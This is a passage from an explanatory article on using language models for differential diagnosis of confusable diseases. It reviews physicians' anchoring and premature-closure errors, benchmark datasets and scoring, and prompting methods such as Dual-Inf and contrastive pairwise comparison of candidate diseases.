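# Telling similar diseases apart with language models: contrastive prompting and anchoring on one diagnosis

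## Differential diagnosis and the errors that cut it short

A differential diagnosis is the list of diseases that could explain a patient's findings, and the term also covers the work of narrowing that list. Physicians need the list because few symptoms are unique to one disease. Breathlessness, for example, can come from heart disease, lung disease, anaemia or a panic attack. Physicians ask questions, examine the patient and order tests to decide which diseases to move up the list and which to drop.

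Large language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Given a vignette, a written patient case used for teaching or testing, a model can return a ranked list of possible diagnoses with reasons. Researchers have tried to improve these lists with contrastive prompting, which instructs the model to compare the candidates by the features that separate them. They have also found that models can settle on one diagnosis too early and stay with it. Physicians make the same error, and nearly all the terms for it come from studies of them.

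Confusable diseases have overlapping symptoms, which makes a differential diagnosis hard to narrow. Myocardial infarction, myocarditis and heart failure, for example, can all cause chest pain, breathlessness and fatigue. A myocardial infarction, or heart attack, happens when part of the heart muscle loses its blood supply, usually because of a blocked artery. Myocarditis is inflammation of that muscle, often after a viral infection. In heart failure, the heart pumps too weakly for the body's needs. *Reading between the troponin lines* cites registry data in which more than 85% of patients with acute myocarditis had chest pain and 19 to 49% were short of breath. *Clinical characteristics, management approaches, and outcomes of patients with heart failure* reports roughly the reverse in a Jordanian registry, where 85.9% of patients arrived breathless, 32.8% had chest pain and 28.5% had fatigue.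 The symptoms shift the odds, but about a third of the heart failure patients still had chest pain, which suggests a different diagnosis.

Time course separates these diseases better. *Rapid N-Terminal Pro-B-Type Natriuretic Peptide (NT-proBNP) Kit as a Differentiating Tool* describes breathlessness as coming on more suddenly in coronary disease than in heart failure, which typically worsens a shortness of breath the patient already had. About 80% of patients with myocarditis had a lung or gut infection two to four weeks earlier, according to *Diagnostic and Therapeutic Options in Myocarditis and Inflammatory Cardiomyopathy*. A finding much more common in one candidate disease than in another is a discriminating feature. Its likelihood ratio, the probability of the finding under one disease divided by its probability under the other, measures how well it discriminates.

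Even a good discriminating feature can mislead. A recent infection should raise suspicion of myocarditis, but patients and doctors often blame the fatigue on the infection instead. Myocarditis can also resemble an infarction on the electrocardiogram and in the blood level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. *When Myocarditis Masquerades as ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction* describes such a case. A patient can also have more than one of the candidate diagnoses, since an infarction can cause acute heart failure.

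### The reasoning errors

Pat Croskerry, a Canadian emergency physician, catalogued the ways differential diagnosis goes wrong. He attributed these errors less to missing knowledge than to predictable habits of thought, which he called "cognitive dispositions to respond". These habits are mostly useful shortcuts, but they cause errors when a case does not fit them.

Anchoring means giving too much weight to an early finding or suggestion and adjusting too little when later evidence disagrees. *Automated detection of heuristics and biases among pathologists in a computer-based system* follows Croskerry in treating an early hypothesis as a legitimate shortcut. Its software flagged a bias only when a pathologist entered a hypothesis, recorded a finding that did not support it, and left the hypothesis unchanged. In *Context and clinical reasoning*, McBee, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2018) had 17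 medical students think aloud about filmed consultations. Some students settled on strep throat for a patient who had HIV, then discounted a new skin lesion, a Kaposi sarcoma, that should have made them consider HIV.

Premature closure is committing to a conclusion before there is enough information to support it. For example, a patient has fatigue and the small red cells typical of iron deficiency, so the physician diagnoses iron deficiency anaemia and looks no further. But the patient has also lost weight for five months and noticed a change in bowel habit, symptoms that could mean colorectal cancer. Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) give this example and the next in *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes*, as part of a taxonomy they adapted for judging a language model's mistakes.

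Confirmation bias affects how a person looks for evidence and interprets it. Given the symptoms "upper abdominal pain, vomiting, pain going into the left arm", someone who already believes the patient has gastritis focuses on the abdominal pain and vomiting and overlooks the arm pain, which suggests a heart attack.

Satisfaction of search, a term from radiology, means ending the search after finding one diagnosis, and so missing a second. In the usual example, a radiologist spots a broken rib on a chest X-ray and misses the small tumour beside it.

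The Einstellung effect, named after a German word for a mental set, occurs when someone applies a familiar pattern to a case whose details call for a different answer. For example, an elderly patient with memory loss, poor appetite and social withdrawal looks like a textbook case of dementia. A physician may diagnose it without considering that depression in old age can look the same, even in a patient who denies feeling low. Diyasena and colleagues classify this example as "representativeness bias", a closely related error.

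These errors interact. In *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, anchoring was associated with premature closure and with delay in reaching the correct diagnosis. The proposed explanation is that a clinician can recover from an anchor by gathering evidence for and against it. Premature closure ends that search too early, and confirmation bias skews it toward evidence that supports the first idea.

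In *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, Martínez and Martínez (2026) give a practical reason for separating the two biases: they need different remedies. Anchoring distorts the weight a person gives to initial information, and in the classic psychology experiments even an arbitrary number could cause it. Pausing before the final decision, or having to give several hypotheses at the outset, may be enough to counter it. Confirmation bias requires a hypothesis that the clinician already favours and affects everything that follows, so the clinician has to look for evidence against that hypothesis.

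When a patient suggests a serious disease and the physician diagnoses it against the evidence, the suggestion may have shifted the physician's starting estimate or set off a one-sided search. Martínez and Martínez argue that nobody can say which without a record of what the physician suspected beforehand. They propose experiments that separately vary whether the early cue is neutral ("you are the 47th patient today") or names a disease, and whether physicians write down their hypotheses before or after the cue. They would also record which tests each physician orders. A wrong diagnosis may also occur without bias. In the HIV case of McBee and colleagues, one student took the sarcoma for a bruise, failing to recognise the evidence rather than discounting it. Labelling errors after the fact is unreliable too. In a vignette study cited by Martínez and Martínez, experts on diagnostic error frequently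 disagreed about which biases a case contained.

### Evidence from physicians

Most evidence on these errors comes from vignettes and small groups, but Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, studied 108,019 emergency visits to US Veterans Affairs hospitals between 2011 and 2018. All the patients had already been diagnosed with congestive heart failure and came in short of breath. Before the physician saw them, a triage nurse recorded the reason for the visit, usually a symptom. In 4.1% of visits, the note also mentioned heart failure. Ly and colleagues tested whether this mention made physicians less likely to test for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs that also causes breathlessness. They adjusted for age, severity of heart failure, several risk factors for clots and other differences, and in effect compared visits to the same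 physician.

| Outcome, adjusted | Note mentions heart failure | Note does not |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for pulmonary embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Minutes to that test, if done | 90.4 | 74.9 |
| Given a BNP blood test, used to assess heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Embolism diagnosed during the visit | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Embolism diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

The most important result is in the last row, where the 30-day rates are nearly equal. This suggests that physicians found the same clots later. If a mention of heart failure had been a real sign that the patient had no clot, the rate should have been lower among these patients.

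However, patients with the label had more severe heart failure and fewer visible risk factors for a clot, so the nurses did not write the words at random. The records also lacked some things a physician would notice, such as swollen legs. The uncertainty around the 30-day difference (from 0.23 points lower to 0.36 higher) allows for a somewhat lower true risk. Ly and colleagues also concede that the patients themselves may have told both nurse and physician that their heart failure was acting up, in which case the physician followed the patient and not the note. Martínez and Martínez would count more tests for the named disease and fewer for its rival as confirmation bias. Ly and colleagues' study is good evidence that an early label changes what physicians do, but weaker evidence that anchoring in the strict sense is the reason. In *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?*, a reply to critics, Ly and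 Song (2023) agreed that earlier research had concentrated on numerical anchors and that controlled experiments on anchoring to a diagnosis would be useful.

The standard reference on premature closure is *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005), which reports on 100 diagnostic errors collected from autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports. Ninety of the errors had caused injury, and 33 of those patients died. The researchers used records and, where possible, interviews to identify contributing factors. Cognitive factors contributed to 74% of cases, and system factors, such as poor communication or inefficient procedures, contributed to 65%. Premature closure was the most common single cause, while faulty knowledge was uncommon.

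However, all 100 cases were errors, and the reviewers knew it. Cases in which a physician stops early at the right diagnosis go unreported, so the study shows how often premature closure accompanies error but not how often it leads to error. *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, a randomised experiment, examines the process more directly by timing students. They spent less time on a case when misleading information came early but not when it came later, and this is the pattern one would expect if they had stopped looking. The paper argues that premature closure results from the false confidence that misleading information creates, and is not itself a bias. It also points to lack of knowledge as a source of susceptibility, which seems to conflict with the 2005 finding. Perhaps both hold, since a physician who does not know which feature separates two candidate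 diagnoses will see no reason to keep looking, and a reviewer may well record that as premature closure.

### What a language model does with a vignette

A language model receives the vignette as a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. Its layers combine information across the whole sequence to calculate a probability for every possible next token, so "chest pain" in one sentence and "three weeks after a cold" in another both affect the result. The program picks one token, appends it and repeats the calculation until it has written an answer. Many recent models first generate intermediate reasoning in the same way, a process known as inference-time reasoning. The model need not keep an explicit table of candidate diagnoses and update it with each finding. The ranked list is also generated text, and *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential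 Diagnoses in Case Reports* warns that it can be fluent and convincing while resting on spurious textual associations.

If a language model keeps to the first disease mentioned regardless of what follows, "anchoring" fairly describes its output, though the cause may have little in common with the human one. A model doesn't get tired during a long shift or have a reputation to protect. It might stay with the early disease because the disease named first in its training text usually turned out to be right, or because later training rewarded agreement with the user. Similarly, if "automation bias", a person's acceptance of a machine's advice over better evidence or judgment, is applied to one model deferring to another, the term may describe the output fairly even if the cause is different.

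Diyasena and colleagues put 193 questions from a British postgraduate medical examination to GPT-5.2, three times in its fast mode and three times in its slower reasoning mode, and got 46 wrong answers out of 1,158. Two reviewers, who did not know which mode had produced each answer, sorted the errors into what the paper calls "cognitive bias-like" categories. They coded three as premature closure and one as anchoring; the largest group was misreadings of the question, with 12. The researchers caution that outputs alone cannot establish the mechanism behind an error, and that the explanation a model displays may not match its internal processing. The low count for anchoring offers little reassurance, because an examination question presents every finding at once beside five possible answers, whereas a patient's findings usually arrive in stages.

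### DDXPlus and top-k accuracy

Comparing prompts or models requires many cases with known answers, but real medical records often don't describe symptoms fully. *DDXPlus* (Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduced a dataset of about 1.3 million synthetic patients, which several later tests of language models use. The dataset covers 49 diseases that can involve cough, sore throat or trouble breathing, including infarction, angina and pericarditis.

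Each patient starts with an age, a sex and a travel history. The generator then draws a disease at a rate that depends on these, and draws the findings from a medical knowledge base that physicians compiled from more than 20,000 papers. Apart from some linked symptoms, it draws each finding independently of the others once disease, age and sex are fixed:

p(findings | disease, age, sex) = product of p(each finding | disease, age, sex)

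On average, each patient has about ten symptoms and three or four items of medical history. A commercial rule-based diagnostic program then uses all these findings to produce a reference differential, with a probability for each candidate diagnosis.

Several of these choices affect what a test score means. Drawing findings independently misses the way they cluster in real patients. To keep rare diseases in the dataset, Fansi Tchango and colleagues raised very low disease rates to 10% and capped high ones at 100%, so a model that relies on realistic frequencies may be at a disadvantage. They also discarded every patient whose reference differential omitted the simulated disease, which removes cases that were too hard for the rule-based program. As *CLIMB* (2026) points out, each record has only one true disease, and the differential lists alternatives to it. A test of satisfaction of search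 therefore has to combine records first. Later studies usually use a sample of the dataset, such as the 730 cases in *H-DDx* (2025).

The usual score is top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct disease is among the first k candidates listed. For N cases, where dᵢ is the correct disease in case i and Lᵢ(k) the first k entries of the model's list,

top-k accuracy = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1[dᵢ ∈ Lᵢ(k)]

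where the bracketed term counts 1 if the disease is there and 0 if it is not. One DDXPlus patient shows how much depends on k. She is 79, smokes, and has stabbing chest pain that gets worse with exertion. Her simulated disease is a collapsed lung. The reference differential puts unstable angina first, at 0.262, and the collapsed lung seventh and last, at 0.060. A model that reproduced this sensible list exactly would score zero at top-1, top-3 and top-5. Across the dataset the simulated disease comes first in the reference differential for a little over 70% of patients, so a very high top-1 score means that a model has learned to guess the simulated disease, which is a different skill from ranking candidates as the reference program does.

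Studies that report top-3 accuracy can also differ in what they count as correct. In *HeartAgent*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models, including GPT-5, on 30 published heart cases and reported top-1 accuracy of 0.333 to 0.433 and top-3 accuracy of 0.467 to 0.556. But their experts had named three reference diagnoses for every case, and the top-3 score seems to measure how many of the three a model recovered. This is harder than placing one correct disease in the top three, so the figures are not directly comparable with top-3 accuracy on DDXPlus.

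## Prompting a model to list and check candidate diseases

To show that contrastive prompting helps, an experiment has to compare it with simpler prompts. The simplest asks for a ranked list of diseases and nothing more. Researchers also ask the model to reason step by step, show it solved cases first, or tell it to reason as a physician would. Short templates look like this:

| Prompt | Template |
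|---|---|
| Ranked list | Read this case. Name the ten likeliest diseases, likeliest first. |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Read this case. Work through it one step at a time, then name the likeliest disease. |
| Worked examples | Here are two solved cases, with the reasoning behind each diagnosis. Now solve this one. |
| Imitated clinical reasoning | Read this case. Write a differential diagnosis first, then use the findings to choose from it. |

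Many studies combine these, which can make it hard to tell which part of a prompt did the work.

### Ranked lists

McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2023) set the early benchmark for ranked lists of diagnoses in *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*. They took 302 cases from the clinicopathological conferences in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which an expert physician works through a puzzling case before pathology establishes the diagnosis. They used a version of Google's PaLM 2 further trained on medical text, and prompted it to list the ten most likely diagnoses and "try to cover many unique possibilities".

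The model ranked the correct disease first in 29.2% of cases and in its top ten in 59.1%. Twenty generalist physicians in internal medicine, working without books or the internet, ranked it first in 15.9% and in their top ten in 33.6%, even though they had images and laboratory tables that the model lacked. McDuff and colleagues also let physicians use the model, which raises separate questions about how it affects their judgment.

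The correct disease was on 177 of the 302 lists and came first on 89 of them. On the other 88, it ranked below at least one wrong disease, and a better comparison of the candidates might have moved it up. It was missing from the remaining 125 lists, so no comparison of the listed candidates could have found it.

Rare diseases are overrepresented in these cases, and each write-up contains enough clues for a specialist to make the diagnosis, which is seldom true when a patient first sees a doctor. About 17% of the cases also overlapped with the model's training text, but McDuff and colleagues found no overlap for cases published from 2022 onwards, and the model did about as well on those.

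In later work with the same conferences, *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025), researchers split 377 cases into successive events, such as "at home, three months before admission", and asked models for a new list of candidate diseases after each. After the first event, OpenAI's o3 had the correct disease on its list in 27% of cases and the older GPT-4o in 24%. By the fifth event, o3 had gained 28 percentage points and GPT-4o only 15. Since the two models started almost level, o3's advantage came mostly from making better use of later evidence.

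Buckley and colleagues also built Dr. CaBot, a system that gives such a model two similar past cases and lets it search 1.6 million medical abstracts before it writes its differential. They ran it with GPT-5.4 on referral letters for 72 patients whom earlier doctors had been unable to diagnose. Specialists had later evaluated and diagnosed 26 of these patients. CaBot named the specific disease or gene for 13 of the 26 and put it first for 12. For the other 46, its answers could be compared only with the specialists' leading suggestion. Some letters also mentioned the diagnosis. In a set of 26 cases whose letters did not, CaBot named the specific disease or gene in eight (31%). That is still striking for patients who had no diagnosis after extensive testing, but it is well below the 64% for all 72.

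### Reasoning steps and imitated physicians

A step-by-step prompt works because the model's written reasoning becomes part of the text it continues, so a sentence such as "the scratching sound suggests pericarditis" helps determine the answer. The prompt can also specify which steps the model should write.

In *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024) compared an ordinary step-by-step prompt with four prompts modeled on how physicians reason. They tested GPT-3.5 on 518 questions and GPT-4 on 498, all from the US medical licensing examination with the answer options removed. Every prompt included the same two example questions, with reasoning written in that prompt's style.

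| Reasoning style | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step by step | 46% | 76% |
| Intuitive: match findings to diseases | 48% | 77% |
| Analytic: reason from bodily mechanisms | 40% | 78% |
| Differential: list candidates, then choose | 38% | 78% |
| Bayesian: update a probability | 42% | 72% |

GPT-3.5 scored almost nine points lower when prompted to write a differential first, while GPT-4's score did not reliably change. On about 300 of the journal's conference cases, GPT-4 scored 38% with the ordinary prompt and 34% with the differential one, a difference that could again be due to chance. GPT-3.5 scored 46% with the ordinary prompt and 31% with a bare question, but the bare question also lacked the worked examples, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the ordinary prompt's step-by-step instruction.

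The worked examples suggest one reason why the differential prompt made so little difference. In one, a man has chest pain and fever two months after a heart attack, with widespread ST elevation on his electrocardiogram, a scratching heart sound and normal troponin. The answer is Dressler syndrome, an inflammation of the sac around the heart that can follow a heart attack. The example's reasoning lists six candidates, including a new heart attack and ordinary pericarditis, then counts the scratching sound and ST elevation in favour of Dressler syndrome, even though ordinary pericarditis also causes both. It doesn't mention the normal troponin, which is evidence against a new heart attack. A model that copied this example would list candidates and then argue for one without ruling out the others.

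The Bayesian example has a similar gap. Bayes' rule updates the odds of a disease with each finding:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio of the finding

The example starts Dressler syndrome at 0.01% and raises it to 5% because of the ST elevation, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 526. That ratio might be reasonable relative to the general population, but it doesn't help separate Dressler syndrome from ordinary pericarditis, because the calculation gives pericarditis no probability of its own. The last step assigns the final 55% to myocardial infarction, apparently by mistake.

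Savage and colleagues offer three explanations for the flat GPT-4 results. The model may not reason as people do, it may already perform as well as it can on these vignettes, or it may reach its answer some other way and then write an explanation in the requested style. If the third is right, a prompt that asks for a comparison may produce one that had no influence on the diagnosis. Errors in the written reasoning were still a useful warning sign. In a sample of 100 GPT-4 rationales, 65% of those for wrong answers contained a false logical statement, compared with 18% of those for correct answers.

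Other studies of structured prompts have mixed results. *Structured clinical reasoning prompt enhances LLM’s diagnostic capabilities* reports a benefit on radiology quiz cases. In *Prompt-dependent performance of multimodal AI model in oral diagnosis*, a step-by-step prompt reached 55% top-1 and 82% top-3 accuracy, compared with 61% and 76% for human experts. The paper found no overall difference in accuracy between the methods, although it calls the choice of prompt a "core determinant" of accuracy.

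### Choosing the worked examples

If worked examples help, well-chosen ones should help more. MedPrompt, which had raised scores on medical examinations, is partly based on this idea. The model writes out its reasoning for a set of solved cases. For each new question, a program finds the solved cases closest in meaning and adds them to the prompt. The model then answers several times, with the options in a different order each time, and the program combines the answers.

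In *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, Chai and Zomorrodi (2025) tested MedPrompt on 36 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. They also tested a variant that picked its three examples at random. Each case has up to five tasks, from differential diagnosis to treatment, and most questions have several correct options. A model's score was the share of the correct options it selected.

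For the differential, MedPrompt mostly did harm. GPT-4o fell from 68.6% to 59.2% with similar examples and to 56.9% with random ones, and Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 62.3% to 47.6% with similar examples. Llama 3.3 70B barely moved from its 69.9%, scoring 72.3% with one variant and 69.0% with the other. The other tasks went as follows, with each cell giving the plain prompt, then random examples, then similar ones:

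| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing tests | 24.8 / 32.9 / 36.9 | 46.5 / 66.8 / 71.5 | 39.1 / 62.7 / 41.8 |
| Immediate steps | 61.8 / 57.4 / 58.9 | 75.3 / 75.3 / 74.3 | 62.2 / 70.2 / 74.1 |
| Treatment | 71.0 / 66.1 / 50.2 | 67.6 / 68.4 / 67.6 | 72.8 / 69.5 / 69.5 |

All three models improved at choosing tests, their weakest task. Chai and Zomorrodi suggest that the added structure helps a model on tasks for which it lacks a good method, but interferes when the model already has one.

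That may be right, but the experiment is small. Only 21 cases included a question about tests. About 30% of those, or roughly six, went into the pool of examples, which left about 15 for the comparison. With so few to choose from, the three "most similar" examples may not be very similar to the case being tested, and a random three will often include some of the same ones. The study is therefore weak evidence that well-matched examples are useless. It does show that a prompt tuned on examination questions can make a differential diagnosis worse.

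Two details of the method may also have exaggerated the harm. Cases that a model solved by step-by-step reasoning went into the example pool first, so the test cases were disproportionately ones where such reasoning had failed. The score for a differential also favors long lists, because it doesn't penalize wrong choices. A model that selected fewer candidates because of the examples would score lower, even if its selections were more accurate.

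### Strong final diagnoses, weak lists

Scoring matters even more for a widely reported result from April 2026. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 vignettes, also from the MSD Manual. Each model received a case in stages and answered questions on the differential, then tests, the final diagnosis and management. The researchers ran every vignette three times, and medical students marked the answers against the manual's key.

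The models often failed more than 80% of the differential questions, but they failed final-diagnosis questions least often of any type. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, the hospital group's own account of the study, reports that every model got more than 90% of final diagnoses right. Rao and colleagues conclude that language models "collapse prematurely onto single answers", whereas clinicians keep several possibilities open.

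However, a differential passed only if it included every correct disease and no incorrect one. Suppose that a question offers n options and a model judges each correctly with probability p, independently of the others. Then

probability of a fully correct list = pⁿ

With ten options and p = 0.85, the chance of getting the whole list right is 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.20. A model that was right about 85% of the individual diseases would fail about 80% of the lists. The same rule lowers scores for final diagnosis much less, because a final diagnosis usually has one correct answer. Marc Succi, the study's senior author, said in Healthcare Innovation's *Implications of AI Chatbots Performing Poorly at Differential Diagnosis* that the models failed at "getting the full list".

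The paper's other results also suggest that most of the gap between the headline pass rates comes from the marking. Overall accuracy, which appears to include partial credit, was between 0.81 and 0.90. In a regression on accuracy, differential questions came out 8 points below the reference type of question and final diagnoses 13 points above it. The difference between them is therefore about 21 points, whereas the headline pass rates differ by more than 70.

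Even with partial credit, Chai and Zomorrodi's three models scored much lower on the differential (62 to 72%) than on the final diagnosis (97 to 98%), using plain prompts and cases from the same manual. But by the final question, the models had also received the test results and the correct answers to every earlier question, which would make it easier for any physician too. The two studies show that models do worse when they have less information and more answers to find, but neither compares them with physicians given the same questions.

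The failure rate is also weak evidence of premature closure. A model that settled on a diagnosis too early would leave plausible diseases off its list, but a model that added one disease too many would also fail. A study would have to count omissions and additions separately to tell the two apart.

Rao and colleagues also combined the five question types into a single score, PrIME-LLM. They plotted a model's accuracies r₁ to r₅ on the five axes of a radar chart and divided the area of the resulting shape by the largest possible area. This works out as

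score = (r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + r₃r₄ + r₄r₅ + r₅r₁) / 5

The score is meant to penalize uneven performance, and the models spread out more on it than on plain accuracy, from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.78 for Grok 4. But multiplying accuracies in pairs produces much of that extra spread by itself, since squaring 0.81 and 0.90 gives 0.66 and 0.81. The models ranked almost identically on the two measures, with a correlation of 0.98.

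The researchers left reasoning off in models where it was optional. Models built for reasoning were still about 4 points more accurate than the rest, so the study probably understates what the best models could do.

### Dual-Inf: from symptoms to diseases and back

All the prompts so far run from findings to diseases. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable differential diagnosis with dual-inference large language models*, added the reverse direction in a method called Dual-Inf. It works in four steps:

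1. The model reads the patient's note and lists candidates, each with the findings that support it.
2. A second call to the model takes those candidates and recalls the symptoms, examination findings and test results that each disease usually produces.
3. A third call checks the two against the note. It deletes explanations that conflict with the recalled knowledge, adds supporting findings that the first step missed, and flags any candidate with fewer than three.
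4. The flagged candidates go back to the first step as feedback, and the model tries again, for up to five rounds.

This procedure checks whether enough of the patient's findings fit each candidate disease, but it doesn't compare the candidates with one another. A disease therefore passes with three findings that every candidate shares, but is flagged if it has only one, even if that finding is nearly decisive.

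In one published example, a 25-year-old man has left-sided chest pain, shortness of breath and faint breath sounds on the left after driving into a tree. The strongest competing method suggested a rib fracture, a pneumothorax (air around the lung) and a bruised lung. Dual-Inf dropped the bruised lung, which had only two supporting findings, and added a haemothorax (blood around the lung), which was in the reference answer. Its evidence for the haemothorax was the same three findings, which fit a pneumothorax equally well. A physician could look for a difference by tapping the chest, which sounds hollow over air and dull over blood, but no step in the procedure requires the model to look for such a finding. Dual-Inf also missed pneumonia, the third disease in the reference answer, although the man had a productive cough and a mild fever.

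To test the method, Zhou and colleagues built a dataset of 570 short notes from medical textbooks and examination questions, covering nine specialties. Physicians wrote a differential for each note, averaging 4.6 diseases, and listed the findings that supported each disease. They did not rank the diseases, so the dataset cannot be used to test whether a method ranks the right one first. Accuracy is the number of correct diagnoses divided by the total number of diagnoses.

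Dual-Inf was compared with four other methods: ordinary step-by-step prompting, a version of Savage and colleagues' diagnostic prompts, Self-Contrast, which re-examines the answers to several different prompts, and self-consistency, which generates five lines of reasoning and keeps the diagnoses they most agree on. With GPT-4, Dual-Inf scored 0.533, while self-consistency, the best of the other four, scored 0.472. Dual-Inf also led by five or six points with GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3. The gain in explanation scores was larger, from 0.334 to 0.446 with GPT-4, although GPT-4o did the scoring. Clinicians who read the explanations for 100 notes also preferred Dual-Inf's.

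The improvement does not come mainly from reasoning backwards. An earlier version of the study, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Differential Diagnosis with Dual-Inference Large Language Models*, gives GPT-4's accuracy with parts of the method removed:

| | No repeat rounds | Up to five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without recalling each disease's symptoms | 0.449 | 0.497 |
| With recall | 0.453 | 0.533 |

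Recalling the symptoms (the backward step) added almost nothing in a single pass. Repeat rounds added about 5 points without the backward step and 8 points with it. So the step helps mostly by giving the model a better basis for its next attempt. Dual-Inf also used more computation than the methods it was compared with. It ran up to five rounds of three steps each, while self-consistency used five lines of reasoning. A fair test of the backward step would give every method the same number of calls.

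The check also depends on what the model learned in training. If it produces the wrong symptoms for a disease, it will compare the patient with a false description. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend stronger models. Dual-Inf still outscored self-consistency, 0.483 to 0.425, on the 142 notes involving a rare disease, where such errors might seem most likely.

A different way of checking candidates separately runs into the same difficulty with close rivals. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* used a small language model to measure how predictable each candidate's name was after the text of the case. For a name of m tokens, t₁ to tₘ,

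perplexity = exp( −(1/m) × Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | case, earlier tokens of the name) )

and a lower value means a better fit. Across 392 case reports, correct diagnoses had a median of 43.3 and incorrect ones 133.3. Within a list, the correct diagnosis scored better than the average wrong one about nine times in ten, but it did not reliably beat the best-scoring wrong candidate. With confusable diseases, that candidate is the one a physician most needs to rule out, which is the reason for asking a model to compare the two directly.

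## Asking the model to compare candidates with each other

Contrastive prompting asks for that direct comparison. A short calculation shows why it ought to help.

### The odds of one disease against another

Suppose that a physician has narrowed the list to diseases A and B, and that A is four times as common as B in patients like this one. The prior odds are then 4 to 1, and each finding multiplies them by its likelihood ratio:

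odds of A against B = prior odds × P(f₁ | A)/P(f₁ | B) × P(f₂ | A)/P(f₂ | B) × …

Here P(f₁ | A) is the probability of the first finding in a patient who has A. The formula assumes that the findings are independent given the disease, so among patients with A, having one finding doesn't make another more or less likely. A symptom that is about equally common in both diseases has a ratio near 1 and hardly changes the odds, even if it is very typical of both.

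Suppose a patient has three symptoms that each occur in 80% of patients with disease A and 75% of patients with disease B. The patient also has a fourth feature that occurs in 10% of patients with A and 60% of patients with B.

| Finding | Likelihood ratio | Odds of A against B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 4.00 | 80% |
| First shared symptom | 0.80/0.75 = 1.07 | 4.27 | 81% |
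| Second shared symptom | 1.07 | 4.55 | 82% |
| Third shared symptom | 1.07 | 4.85 | 83% |
| Separating feature | 0.10/0.60 = 0.17 | 0.81 | 45% |

The three shared symptoms together add only three percentage points to A's probability, and the last feature takes away 38. A tally of matching findings is tied at 3 to 3 before the last feature, even though A is almost five times as likely as B, and is 3 to 4 after it. The tally ends up favoring the right disease, but only by luck, because it doesn't include the prior odds. If those were 9 to 1 for A, the tally would still favor B, but A would be more likely, at 65%.

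Comparison can also exaggerate the difference between two diseases. If a model ignores the shared symptoms and looks only at the separating feature, B will seem much more likely, even though the two diseases are still almost equally likely. Overlapping findings cause a similar error. If a blood test measures the same thing as the fourth feature and has the same frequencies, counting both would lower A's probability to 12%, although the test added no information.

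### A contrastive prompt and where it fails

The calculation translates into a prompt with four instructions:

1. List the five likeliest diseases for this case.
2. For each pair, name the findings that are much more common in one disease than in the other. Leave out findings that both usually cause.
3. Mark each of these findings as present, absent or not mentioned, and quote the words in the case that show it.
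4. Decide which disease is likeliest, allowing for how common each one is. If the findings don't separate the leading two, answer "unresolved" and name a test that would.

*CDEG* (2026) contains a similar prompt for two diagnoses, with an instruction not to infer findings that nobody observed and the option to return "UNRESOLVED". Comparing every pair takes much more computation on longer lists, since n candidates make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Five candidates make 10 pairs and ten make 45, so it is sensible to compare only the leading few.

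The first instruction fails if the correct disease isn't on the list, which is common. In the study by McDuff and colleagues, even physicians working with the language model had the correct disease in their top ten in only 51.7% of cases. *Social Chain of Thought* (2026) reports a recall of 53% for Dual-Inf, the method that reasons from symptoms to diseases and back, which means its lists left out nearly half of the diseases that physicians had listed.

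The second instruction depends on the model's knowledge of the diseases. A model can invent a feature that distinguishes them, or assign a real one to the wrong disease. If it treated the fourth feature above as six times as common in A as in B, instead of the reverse, it would give A a probability of 97% rather than 45%. A prompt in *MedEinst* (2026) guards against this by listing the typical symptoms of both diseases and telling the model to use no other knowledge.

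The third instruction separates "absent" from "not mentioned" because they affect the odds differently. If a physician looked for the fourth feature and didn't find it, the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.40, or 2.25, and the probability of A rises from 83% to 92%. If nobody looked, the probability should stay at 83%, but a model that treats "not mentioned" as "absent" will raise it to 92%.

Models can also misuse findings that the record does describe as absent. In *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) gave five small open models different subsets of each patient's findings and measured how their preferences among the candidates changed. They distinguished hiding "no chest pain" from saying that the patient had chest pain. Five medical reviewers judged 130 of the strongest effects and found 11 clinically invalid. All 11 were among the 20 that the researchers'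 software had flagged as misuse of an absent finding. In one, the absence of recent travel raised a model's support for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. The researchers had deliberately included suspicious effects in the sample, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Across the five models, misuse of absent findings made up only 1.2 to 3.0% of the total strength of the effects on DDXPlus, the synthetic patient dataset.

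At the fourth step, the answer may depend on the order in which the prompt lists the candidates. *SlideJev* (2026), a trained system for diagnosis from microscope slides, avoids this by checking each candidate in a separate input, and it gave the same answers in all four orders tested. Putting the candidates into one prompt made it less accurate and less consistent, although that change also altered how the model gave its answer. Removing the system's comparison of candidates also lowered accuracy. It may therefore be best to assess each candidate separately before comparing them. With an ordinary prompt, a simple precaution is to repeat the comparison with the diseases in reverse order.

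### Feature tables

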